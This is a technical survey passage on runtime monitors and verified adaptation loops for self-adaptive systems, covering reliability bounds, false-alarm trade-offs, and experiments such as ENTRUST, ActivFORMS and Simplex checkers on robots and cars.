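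Shared components can also link the channels. Engineers normally forbid a checker to use outputs from the learned software it guards, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for relaxing this rule. The paper represents a vehicle's software as a graph in which faults spread along the arrows. A checker for obstacle detection may use a learned lane detector if no path of arrows connects the lane detector to the obstacle detector. But both detectors may use the same camera, and glare could make them fail together even though neither depends on the other.

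### Missed hazards and needless interventions

So far the calculations have covered only missed hazards. Littlewood and Rushby give needless interventions a separate formula, for systems in which one channel does the work and a monitor can raise an alarm:

- missed hazards per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *F*A × *P*₁
- needless interventions per hour ≤ *M*₂ + *F*B × *P*₂

*F*A is the rate at which the working channel fails dangerously, and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss such a failure. *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes needless interventions, and *F*B is the rate of those interventions if the flaw is present. The two *M* terms cover shared parts such as sensors.

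A reliable working channel reduces missed hazards but not needless interventions, which can happen at any time during normal operation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that a *P*₁ of 1 in 1,000 is already very useful, while *P*₂ may have to be as low as 1 in 1,000,000 if needless interventions are dangerous and testing cannot show that *F*B is small.

They describe a case in which a monitor's intervention was dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor on the aircraft triggered a reset that blanked their main displays for a time. The monitor was designed to reject roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and to reset on the assumption that a data connection had failed, but the roll rates were real. Because the monitor worked exactly as specified, a higher probability of perfection would not have helped.

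The best threshold for a monitor depends partly on how much harm its needless interventions cause. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots enters aisles a million times a year, and on 100 of those entries the controller would drive a robot into someone if nothing intervened. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Standard threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 5% | 1% |
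| Safe entries blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Collisions a year from missed hazards | 5 | 1 |
| Needless stops a year | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Collisions a year from needless stops, if 1 stop in 2,000 causes one | 0.5 | 5 |
| All collisions a year | 5.5 | 6 |

The cautious setting misses far fewer hazards, but total collisions rise because when the robots stop, vehicles behind run into them. If only 1 needless stop in 20,000 caused a collision, the cautious setting would have about 1.5 collisions in total and the other about 5. The two settings would be equally safe at a rate of about 1 in 2,250, assuming all collisions are equally serious. Only about 1% of the cautious setting's stops are necessary, so staff may also start to ignore or disable it.

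A guarantee may cover only false alarms or only missed alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a mathematical certificate still holds for a running system. The monitor's false-alarm rate has a proven limit, but its ability to detect real violations was tested by experiment. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks missed alarms and false alarms separately, each against its own risk threshold.

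Even the best possible monitor makes mistakes if it cannot observe everything relevant. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a "cautious" monitor as one that never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor would from the same observations. Such a monitor can still underestimate the true risk.

### Calculating with known error rates

For a monitor known to be imperfect, assessors can use measured error rates instead. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek (2026) uses how often the monitor misses hazards, how often it raises false alarms, and how long it takes to detect a hazard to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

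A simpler calculation shows how such a limit can work. Suppose the robot will face 20 hazards next year, and for each one the monitor has a 1% chance of missing it and a 0.5% chance of detecting it too late. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.015 = 0.3, so the probability of at least one failure is no more than 30%, even if failures tend to occur together. Over four years at the same rate of hazards, the calculation gives 1.2, which is not a useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

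The error rates must be per hazard rather than per check, because a monitor usually checks many times during each hazard. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes a vehicle with plenty of room that can misjudge the risk for two cycles without breaking its safety rule. If each check had an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of three errors in a row would be one in a million. But a dirty sensor could cause all three, and the probability would then be close to 1%. Errors can therefore be dependent within a single monitor as well as between two channels.

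Al-Eryani points out that these methods assume errors are random and occur at a measurable rate. An attacker who controls the monitor's inputs can choose when the monitor fails, so past error rates no longer predict future ones.

### When the controller learns

Error rates can also change without an attacker. A monitor's detection rate is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates, so it can fall when the controller changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

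Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards a year, of which 80 are easy for the monitor to catch and 20 are hard. The monitor catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so it catches 80 in total and misses 20. Training then reduces the controller's easy hazards to 10 but raises its hard ones to 30. The controller now creates only 40 hazards, but the monitor catches about 15 and misses about 25, so the complete system is more dangerous even though the controller on its own is safer.

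Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in driving simulations. They saved a neural-network controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random variations. The safety monitor did not learn. It used a laser scanner, which the controller did not use, and braked if a collision seemed close.

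Each controller ran without the monitor until it crashed or finished the trip. The same run was then replayed, with the monitor allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, to test whether braking then could have prevented it. In the lightest traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the first controller's crashes but only 57% of the last one's.

The clearest reversal came when they doubled the number of vehicles:

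| | Second controller | Fifth controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes prevented by the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. An assessor who assumed that the monitor's detection rate had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth controller, averaged over all four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

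The monitor still reduced crashes for every controller. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim to know how common it is. Their simulated car was very immature, and even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic.

The method also left out harm from needless braking, because the monitor could not brake before the final two seconds. The monitor's false-alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%. If that is the share of safe simulation steps with an alarm, then at ten steps per second the monitor would raise a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average. A real car would probably brake that often, and other vehicles might run into it.

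Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the controller with the monitor's alarms would strengthen the effect. It plausibly could, because training would remove the hazards that the monitor detects and leave those it misses.

Other work tries to make the guarantee account for such changes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives an upper limit on the probability of missing a fault. The limit is the sum of three terms: a tolerance set by the designer, a term that shrinks as the monitor's calibration data grows, and the difference between the faults in that data and those in operation. If the first two terms add up to 2% and an adaptation makes a fifth of the faults entirely new, the limit rises to 22%. However, nobody knows the third term in advance.

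*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses a limit that applies to every controller in a stated class, so the limit still holds when one controller in the class replaces another. The method assumes that engineers have already certified the fallback for the whole class, so they still have to show that each adaptation stays within that class.

A perfect checker would avoid the problem, because it would catch every hazard whatever the controller did. Littlewood and Rushby's bound can therefore still hold after the controller changes, provided assessors update *p*A and the change does not affect the checker, its sensors or the conditions under which it is perfect. A faster controller could violate those conditions by leaving the checker too little time to stop the robot.

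### The numbers an assessor needs

| Number | How to estimate it | After the controller changes |
|---|---|---|
| How often the controller creates a hazard | Random tests that match real operation | Measure it again |
| Probability that the checker is imperfect | Expert judgement based on proofs, tests and simplicity | Check that its assumptions still hold |
| Probability of a shared fault | Analysis of common requirements, sensors and software | Check for new connections |
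| Share of hazards caught in time | Simulated or replayed hazards from the current controller | Measure it again |
| Rate of needless interventions | Normal operation with the checker recording alarms but unable to act | Measure it again |
| Harm caused by each kind of error | Incident data and expert judgement | Review it if speeds, loads or surroundings change |

Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing a feasible way to demonstrate failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. They regard a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible, but admit that assessors had no experience of estimating it. This estimate is probably the weakest part of the calculation, since no test measures the probability of imperfection directly.

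The share of hazards caught is easier to measure, but a self-adaptive system may change before engineers can finish measuring it. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of hazards, they need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the warehouse robot meets one hazard a week, that would take almost six years. If a robot retrains its controller every night, engineers would need 300 new hazards before each morning, which only a simulation could supply.

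## Experiments with systems that verify their options before adapting

A self-adaptive system can change before engineers have finished measuring how safe it is, so some researchers build verification into the adaptation loop. Before each change, the loop uses a model of the system to check its options and discards those that would break a requirement. ENTRUST and ActivFORMS are two complete systems of this kind. In both, the loop uses the verifier's results to choose an option, so the choice and the check depend on the same model. Each system also has a simple fallback for when the verifier finds no acceptable option or runs out of time.

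### An underwater vehicle with 147 options

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) presents ENTRUST, a method for building a self-adaptive system together with its assurance case. The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that collects data about the sea with three sensors, all of which measure the same thing, such as salinity. The sensors take 5, 4 and 4 measurements per second and use 3, 2.4 and 2.1 joules per measurement, respectively. The chance that a measurement is accurate enough depends on the vehicle's speed.

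The loop can switch each sensor on or off and choose one of 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. There are seven ways to have at least one sensor on, which gives 7 × 21 = 147 options. The vehicle has four requirements:

- It takes at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- Its sensors use no more than 120 joules every 10 metres.
- Among the options that meet both limits, it uses the one with the lowest cost, which combines energy use and travel time.
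- If the loop finds no such option within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the vehicle stops.

A continuous-time Markov chain models each sensor as a set of states, with random times between moves from one state to the next. A sensor that is on waits for a random time, takes a measurement that is accurate with some probability, and starts again. The model checker PRISM calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use over the time the vehicle needs to travel 10 metres. This method, called runtime quantitative verification, calculates these values from the whole model instead of estimating them from samples.

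Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2.8 metres per second and using sensors 2 and 3 when sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one.

- **Monitor.** The loop detects the new rate and enters it in the model.
- **Analyse.** PRISM calculates the results for all 147 options. The loop discards those that break either limit and compares the costs of the rest. The cheapest uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
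- **Plan.** The loop decides to switch sensor 1 on, then switch sensor 3 off, then change the speed.
- **Execute.** It sends these commands to the vehicle.

A rough calculation shows why this option passes. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.1 seconds. In that time, the two sensors take about 28 measurements, of which 21 should be accurate according to PRISM. The sensors use 77 joules, plus a little for switching.

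However, 21 is an average, and the formula that PRISM checks is weaker than the requirement it represents, as with the nuclear robot's warning rule. The requirement is at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres, but the formula only requires the expected number to be at least 20. In the model, measurements occur at random times, so a 10-metre stretch with an average of 21 will have fewer than 20 more than a third of the time.

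Calinescu and colleagues simulated 2,100 seconds of operation in which sensors slowed down and recovered. A vehicle that kept its original settings would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the three slowdowns. ENTRUST found an acceptable option each time. For example, when sensors 2 and 3 both slowed down, it used sensor 1 alone at 2.1 metres per second. In further tests with three to six sensors and random values for energy use, it found an acceptable option whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

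These tests are good evidence that the loop works as designed, but they only included faults that the model could represent. If a sensor kept its normal rate but started giving wrong readings, the loop would still treat them as accurate, because the model derives accuracy from the vehicle's speed.

### Choosing services for currency trades

Calinescu and colleagues based their second example on the software of a European currency brokerage. It uses six services, which fetch exchange rates, look for trades, assess a country's economy, send alarms, place orders and confirm them. Two providers offer each service, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of providers.

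A request must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, and the services must take no more than five seconds in total. The loop then minimises a mixture of price and response time. If it finds no acceptable combination within two seconds, the system skips the ordering step so that it does not trade on old or incorrect data. The model is a discrete-time Markov chain that represents a request's path from one service to the next and the chance of failure at each.

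In one test, the reliability of the exchange-rate service fell from 0.976 to 0.9. The loop replaced it with a service that had a reliability of 0.995 and cost twice as much. This made the whole system more reliable than it needed to be, so the loop also switched to a faster but slightly less reliable service for assessing economies. A rule that replaced only the failing service would have missed this speedup.

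The researchers ran a prototype on a laptop with simulated changes, not on the brokerage's live system. Checking all the options took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. Both results meet the two-second deadline but leave little room for more options. A fourth sensor would raise the vehicle's options from 147 to 315, and at 10 milliseconds each, checking them would take over three seconds. The actual time would probably be longer, because the model of each option would grow too. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations.

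### An assurance case with blanks to fill in

ENTRUST's assurance case is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Before release, engineers fill in the parts that will not change. For the vehicle, these include proofs that the loop cannot deadlock, that it eventually makes a plan whenever a requirement is violated, and that it selects a speed of zero if the analysis takes too long. The model checker UPPAAL typically took several minutes for each proof and never more than 12.

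The diagram has blanks for the current configuration and the evidence that it meets the other requirements. After sensor 3 slowed down, the system filled these with "sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second" and "21 measurements". The evidence is ready before the change because the loop uses it to choose an option. Auditors can read the current and earlier versions of the case, and a human supervisor could use a new version to decide whether to approve a major change.

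The completed case still depends on claims that ENTRUST does not check. Separate arguments must show that engineers identified the relevant failures, that the models are accurate, and that the vehicle carries out its commands. For example, if a damaged propeller held the vehicle at 2 metres per second when its command was 3.2, it would need five seconds to cover 10 metres, and its two sensors would use at least 123 joules, which is over the energy limit. The loop monitors the sensors' measurement rates but not the vehicle's actual speed, so the assurance case would still record that the vehicle meets the limit.

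Calinescu and colleagues' evidence for the verification tools, UPPAAL and PRISM, is their long record of successful use, which is also weaker than the proofs the tools produce. The researchers judged for themselves whether the finished cases were valid, and they acknowledge that they would need evidence from industrial use before approaching a regulator.

### A sensor network that runs its own verified model

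*ActivFORMS*, by Danny Weyns and Usman Iftikhar, describes a similar approach and tests it on a real network of 15 battery-powered radio sensors in buildings at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. The sensors control access to laboratories, detect people and measure temperature. They send their data to a central gateway, either directly or, if they are further away, through other sensors. Weather and Wi-Fi interfere with the signals, and the amount of data varies with people's movements.

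In the usual approach, every sensor transmits at full power and sends each data packet by every available route. This loses few packets but drains the batteries. The adaptation loop instead sets the power of each radio link from recent signal measurements, then decides how to divide the packets between routes. Packets can be split between two routes in steps of 20%, which gives six possible splits. Three such choices give 6³ = 216 options. The loop must keep packet loss at or below 10% while using as little energy as possible. Its fallback is the usual approach.

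The loop consists of four timed automata (automata with clocks), one for each MAPE-K step. For example, the automaton for the analysis step starts a clock when it requests verification and switches to the fallback procedure if the clock passes eight minutes. Before deployment, the researchers used Uppaal to check the four automata together for deadlocks and similar faults. The checks took 1.55 seconds on average.

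In both ActivFORMS and ENTRUST, a program called a virtual machine runs the verified diagrams directly, which avoids the mistakes programmers might make when translating them into code. The proofs therefore apply to the loop that runs in operation, provided that the virtual machine works correctly. It has been tested extensively, but not proved correct. During verification, small models replace the network and the runtime verifier, and the proofs cover only the behaviour that these models trigger.

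### How many simulations an option needs

ActivFORMS uses statistical model checking to compare options at runtime. For each option, it simulates the journeys of many packets to estimate the share that get lost. Engineers can choose how accurate the estimate should be.

Let *p* be the true probability of loss in the model and *p̂* the share of packets lost in *N* independent simulations. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more:

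P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

To make this chance no greater than α, the loop needs

*N* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, α is also 0.05. The numerator is ln 40, or about 3.69, and the denominator is 0.005, so the loop needs 738 runs for each option.

| Maximum error | Confidence | Runs per option | Runs for 216 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 95% | 738 | 159,408 |
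| 5 percentage points | 99% | 1,060 | 228,960 |
| 1 percentage point | 90% | 14,979 | 3,235,464 |
| 1 percentage point | 95% | 18,445 | 3,984,120 |

Increasing accuracy takes much more time than increasing confidence, because the error is squared in the formula while α appears only inside a logarithm. *ActivFORMS* reports that reducing the error from 5 points to 1 at 95% confidence raised the average time to estimate packet loss for one option from 8 to 204 milliseconds, close to the 25-fold increase the formula predicts.

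Uppaal's statistical tool usually needs fewer runs than the table lists, because it recalculates its margin of error as results arrive and stops when the margin is small enough. For a loss of about 10%, roughly 2,400 runs should give a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 90% confidence, instead of the table's almost 15,000.

An error of 5 percentage points is large when the limit is 10%. In one example, the loop chose an option with an estimated loss of 9.5%. The true loss could be 10.5% if the estimate was off by 1 point, and 14.5% if it was off by 5.

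The confidence level also applies to each option separately. At 90% confidence, about 22 of the 216 estimates could be wrong by more than the stated error. The loop then picks the option with the lowest energy use among those that seem to pass, but some may seem to pass only because the simulations underestimated their losses. To be 95% confident that all 216 estimates are within 5 points, the loop would need 1,813 runs per option, about two and a half times as many as before. Simulating the chosen option again with new random numbers before applying it would take fewer runs.

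Simulation is poorly suited to rare hazards. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 21% chance of appearing in 2,400 runs. To show with 95% confidence that the fault's probability is below 1 in 10,000, the loop would need about 30,000 runs without a failure for each option, or about 6.5 million for all 216 options. ActivFORMS does not use the special methods that exist for simulating rare events, and the researchers exclude such events from its scope. Simulation also cannot reveal a fault that the model leaves out, however many runs it uses.

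### Results on the campus network

The researchers compared three approaches on the real network, running each for 12 hours. The loop could adapt once every nine and a half minutes. For statistical checking, they set a maximum error of 1 point in packet loss at 90% confidence.

| | Usual full-power approach | Loop with PRISM | Loop with statistical checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average packet loss | 2.6% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
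| Average energy use, in coulombs | 17.2 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Options checked each time | None | About 8 | 216 |
| Average time to adapt | None | 480 seconds | 37 seconds |

Statistical checking reduced energy use by 27% and kept packet loss well within the limit. Part of the energy saving came from accepting lower reliability than the usual approach, which lost about half as many packets. A building manager who wanted as few lost packets as possible would need to set a stricter limit.

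PRISM analyses each option more thoroughly, but it had time to check only about 8 of the 216, so it often missed better ones. Even so, checking 8 options at random reduced energy use by 23%, and checking all of them added only a few percentage points. In this network, much of the benefit seems to have come from replacing a wasteful default, and less from searching every option.

The *ActivFORMS* experiment gives better evidence about the model than ENTRUST's simulations, because the researchers measured packet loss on real radios. If the model had seriously underestimated losses, the measurements would probably have shown it. However, interference could have differed between the three runs, and the experiment covered a single small network. A bad choice would also have done little harm, since losing a temperature reading does not injure anyone.

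### The adaptation deadline

In each cycle, the sensors send data for eight minutes, which is how long the loop has to check its options. The remaining minute and a half is for sending the sensors new settings. In tests of larger networks, every five extra sensors multiplied the number of options by six.

| Sensors | Options | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 216 | 37 seconds (measured, including adaptation) |
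| 20 | 1,296 | 3.6 minutes (estimated) |
| 25 | 7,776 | 26.4 minutes (estimated) |
| 25, with looser accuracy settings | 7,776 | 6.5 minutes (estimated) |

The researchers estimated these times by timing one randomly chosen option and multiplying the result by the number of options. They conclude that the approach works well for networks of up to 25 sensors. But with 25 sensors, it meets the deadline only if the permitted error in packet loss rises from 1 point to 5, which weakens the guarantee. With 30 sensors, even the looser check would take about 39 minutes for the 46,656 options if the time per option stayed the same.

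When time runs out, ActivFORMS uses the best option it has checked so far that meets the goals, or the full-power fallback if there is none. That is reasonable for a network whose fallback works well but wastes energy. ENTRUST's fallback is more disruptive because the vehicle stops, which interrupts its mission. Before stopping, it could travel up to 10 metres at top speed without taking suitable measurements.

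A long check also relies on old information. If a new source of Wi-Fi interference appears in the sixth minute, the loop may choose an option that suited the conditions at the start. Both methods therefore assume that conditions change more slowly than the loop can check and adapt. Calinescu and colleagues suggest saving recent results and checking likely configurations in advance. In their earlier work on a similar vehicle, these two techniques made selection more than ten times faster in many scenarios.

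### Using learning to shrink the set of options

The loop can also meet the deadline by checking fewer options, using a learned filter like the one in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*. If such a filter kept 300 of the 7,776 options in the network of 25 sensors, for example, the loop could check them in one minute with the stricter accuracy setting, which takes about 0.2 seconds per option.

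If the loop still verifies every option that the filter keeps, the guarantee for each of those options is as strong as before, because a bad prediction cannot make an unacceptable option pass the check. However, the loop does not verify the options that the filter removed, so it can no longer guarantee that its choice is the best available or, when nothing passes, that no acceptable option exists.

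How much this matters depends on how many acceptable options there are. If half of all options meet the goals, even a random sample of eight will include at least one of them 99.6% of the time, which may help explain why PRISM did so well on the campus network. If only 5% of options meet the goals, the figure falls to 34%. A good filter should do much better than a random sample, but it may fail when a new fault makes most options unacceptable, because its training data may contain nothing similar. The system would then use its fallback needlessly just when adapting mattered most, which would raise energy use by more than a third on the campus network and stop the underwater vehicle.

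If the filter learns only from the options that the loop verifies, it can also remove options that would have passed without anyone noticing. Verifying a few of the removed options at random would reveal such errors but take some extra time.

### Changing requirements while the system runs

*ActivFORMS* also tested adding a requirement while the campus network was running. The new requirement, added after 12 hours, limited average delay to 5% of the cycle time. Adding it first required writing the new goal, building a model to predict delay, and verifying the changed automata. The software then waited until all four automata were idle, stored any incoming signals, copied the old values into the new version, and resumed.

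Average delay fell from 18.6% of the cycle to a level too small to measure. Packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, energy use rose by 2%, and checking time rose from 24 to 46 seconds. The experiment shows that engineers can add a goal without shutting down the network, but not that a system can decide for itself which goals it should have.

A requirement is harder to change while a monitor is checking it. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with medical sensors worn by a patient. In each cycle, a central unit requests data. The thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that. The monitor is an automaton whose current state records which reply is due, and it moves to an error state if a reply is late.

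Suppose a doctor adds a glucose sensor after the thermometer has replied. If the software restarts the monitor with the new rule, the monitor loses its record of that reply. Carwehl and colleagues warn that it might then require data that has already arrived. The automaton in their example starts by waiting for a new cycle, so it could also ignore the rest of the current cycle and fail to detect that the pulse sensor never replied.

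Their method edits the automaton and keeps its current state. To add the glucose sensor, it inserts a new waiting state after the one for the pulse sensor. To remove a sensor, it deletes the corresponding state, and if the monitor is in that state, the monitor moves to the next one. Other edits can change a deadline, replace one event with another, or let the sensors reply in any order. Each edit instruction joins the same queue as the sensor events, so the monitor checks events before it against the old rule and events after it against the new one.

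Carwehl and colleagues tested the method on an Arduino, a small circuit board with 8 kilobytes of memory. The monitor needed 0.13 milliseconds to process an event, and each automaton took up 355 to 1,136 bytes. The monitor correctly classified all 180 test sequences, half of which contained violations. The researchers generated these sequences from the same kinds of rule that the monitors check, so the result is evidence that the rules were translated correctly into automata, but little evidence that the rules are medically right. Editing a monitor was over five times faster than replacing and restarting it, and it also preserved the record, which probably matters more to a patient than the speed.

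An editable monitor is also easier to weaken. Deleting the thermometer's reply from the rule is correct if a nurse has removed the thermometer, but it silences a valid alarm if the thermometer has failed and the patient still needs it. In both cases, the method preserves the monitor's state and lets it continue without a gap. Carwehl and colleagues therefore have a person decide which requirements to change. If the adaptation loop could edit the rule without a person, it could hide a violation instead of correcting the system, and the monitor would lose the independence that Diemert and Weber require.

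## Experiments with checkers around learned controllers and language-model agents

ENTRUST and ActivFORMS choose among options that engineers can model. Other systems leave the choice to a neural network or language model, which engineers cannot verify in the same way, so safety depends on a separate checker.

Shielded reinforcement learning is an early version of this arrangement. In successors such as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield's model matches the simulated environment exactly. On physical machines, the model always differs somewhat from the real environment, and the experiments below suggest that this difference matters more than the choice of checker.

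### A neural network on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts, to run a neural network and its checker on the same chip. The network ran under Linux in one part. The other part contained the monitor, the fallback and the motor commands, so that a fault or cyberattack on the Linux side would not reach them.

Their first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. It was controlled by a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm, using an energy function like the one in the Simplex example. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switched to a standard linear controller when the index reached 1 and switched back once it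 fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. In one test, a strong push made the network drive the pendulum towards instability, and the linear controller brought it back.

The monitor tested the pendulum's current state, although the researchers acknowledge that a guarantee would require testing the predicted next state. They left the prediction out to save time, and because the estimated region was very conservative and testing only the current state never caused a problem in their experiments. The slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

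The second machine was a rover driving along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. The network steered using three distances from a laser scanner, and the monitor used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. The outer zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second, and the inner zone stopped the rover until a human operator approved a restart. The rover stopped in time when it drove at a wall at almost 3 metres per second. When a cardboard box landed in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

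The side zones gave weaker protection because their size depended on an assumption about the untrusted controller. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many needless stops. The researchers kept the zones small, reasoning that the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, which removed that limit. The monitor slowed the rover in the turns, and the rover finished the course.

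In these demonstrations, Nesti and colleagues did not run repeated trials with and without the monitor, so the results include no rates for missed hazards or unnecessary interventions.

### Several fallbacks on a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their delivery robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path. They used two fallbacks: a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovers sooner.

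The first simulations used the same equations that had been used to compute the robot's recoverable regions. In each run, the untrusted controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. Checking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep every run within the limit, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres over several thousand runs. With both fallbacks available, the untrusted controller could take the robot an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor intervened, 3 to 5 centimetres farther than with either fallback alone (0.41 and 0.39 metres).

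The same check failed badly on the real robot. The table combines the results for circular paths with three curvatures, with each fallback used alone and both used together.

| How far ahead the monitor checked | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
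| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensates for these omissions, but the researchers found a sufficient distance by trial. The case for the final version's safety therefore depends on the experiment as well as the proof. The experiment was small, and its 70 interventions without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

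At the 0.5-second setting, all three violations occurred with both fallbacks enabled, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. Neither fallback caused a violation when enabled alone. Enabling both gained a few centimetres in simulation but may have made the real robot less safe.

The last test used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver on an urban track. The monitor checked 0.6 seconds ahead, between the setting that sometimes failed and the one that did not. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the monitor intervened about once per run for roughly a second. There were no unmonitored runs for comparison, so it is unclear whether those interventions were necessary.

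The monitor's main source of false alarms was its estimate of how sharply the path bends, which it makes by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it uses few points, noise can look like a sharp bend and cause a needless intervention, but if it uses many, a real bend can look gentler than it is and the monitor can miss a hazard. The researchers used many points on the real robot, but the monitor still intervened needlessly when the navigation software replanned the path and the estimated curvature jumped. They excluded interventions at the start and end of the urban runs, which had a similar cause. A self-adaptive robot might replan often, so these false alarms could be more common in service than in the tests.

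The checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. Computing the regions for one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so if an adaptation changed the robot's motion, the regions would be out of date for at least that long.

### Two-way exchange in Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues address needless interventions by letting the checker and the learned system exchange information. They build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars in which a verified laser-based detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the checker brakes to a full stop. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and applies only at speeds from which the car can stop in time. The checker has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for some obstacles that are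 not in the car's way.

Synergistic Simplex adds a link from the checker to the planner and another from the learned lane detector to the checker. When a plan fails the check, the checker sends the planner the violated constraint, for example as the obstacle's position, and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails, the car brakes. The lane detector sends the lane positions to the checker, which then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

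The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, running each case ten times. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| | Learned system alone | Original checker | Checker with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

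Lane information reduced the number of stops for an obstacle in the next lane from nine to three. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either checker and 10.5 seconds without one. The roads had no traffic, the weather was clear, and the obstacles stood still.

The driving system in these tests could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested the other link separately, with a different planner and simulator. In that setup, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The two links have not yet worked together in one vehicle.

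The first link hardly weakens the separation between the trusted and learned parts, because every new plan must pass the same check as the old one. Its main drawback is the delay it adds, which the proof leaves out. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres during 0.2 seconds of replanning, so the checker has to allow for that distance before it triggers replanning.

The second link does weaken the separation. Suppose the learned obstacle detector misses a parked van in the car's lane, and the lane detector misplaces the lane boundary, so the van appears to be in the next lane. The original checker would brake, but the new one would only release the throttle, and the car could hit the van.

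Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is higher when both detectors fail. They describe the increase as marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in that case. Their formulas can be used to estimate its size. Let *a* be the probability that a lane error causes an accident through the planner, *b* the probability that a missed obstacle causes one if the checker does not prevent it, and *c* the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. When both detectors fail, the probability of an accident is:

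- *a* + *b* − *ab* with no checker
- *a* with the original checker
- *a* + *bc* − *abc* with the checker that uses lane information

With invented values of 0.2 for *a*, 0.9 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the risk is 0.92 with no checker, 0.20 with the original checker and 0.56 with the link. In this example, the link almost triples the risk compared with the original checker, but the car is still safer than with no checker.

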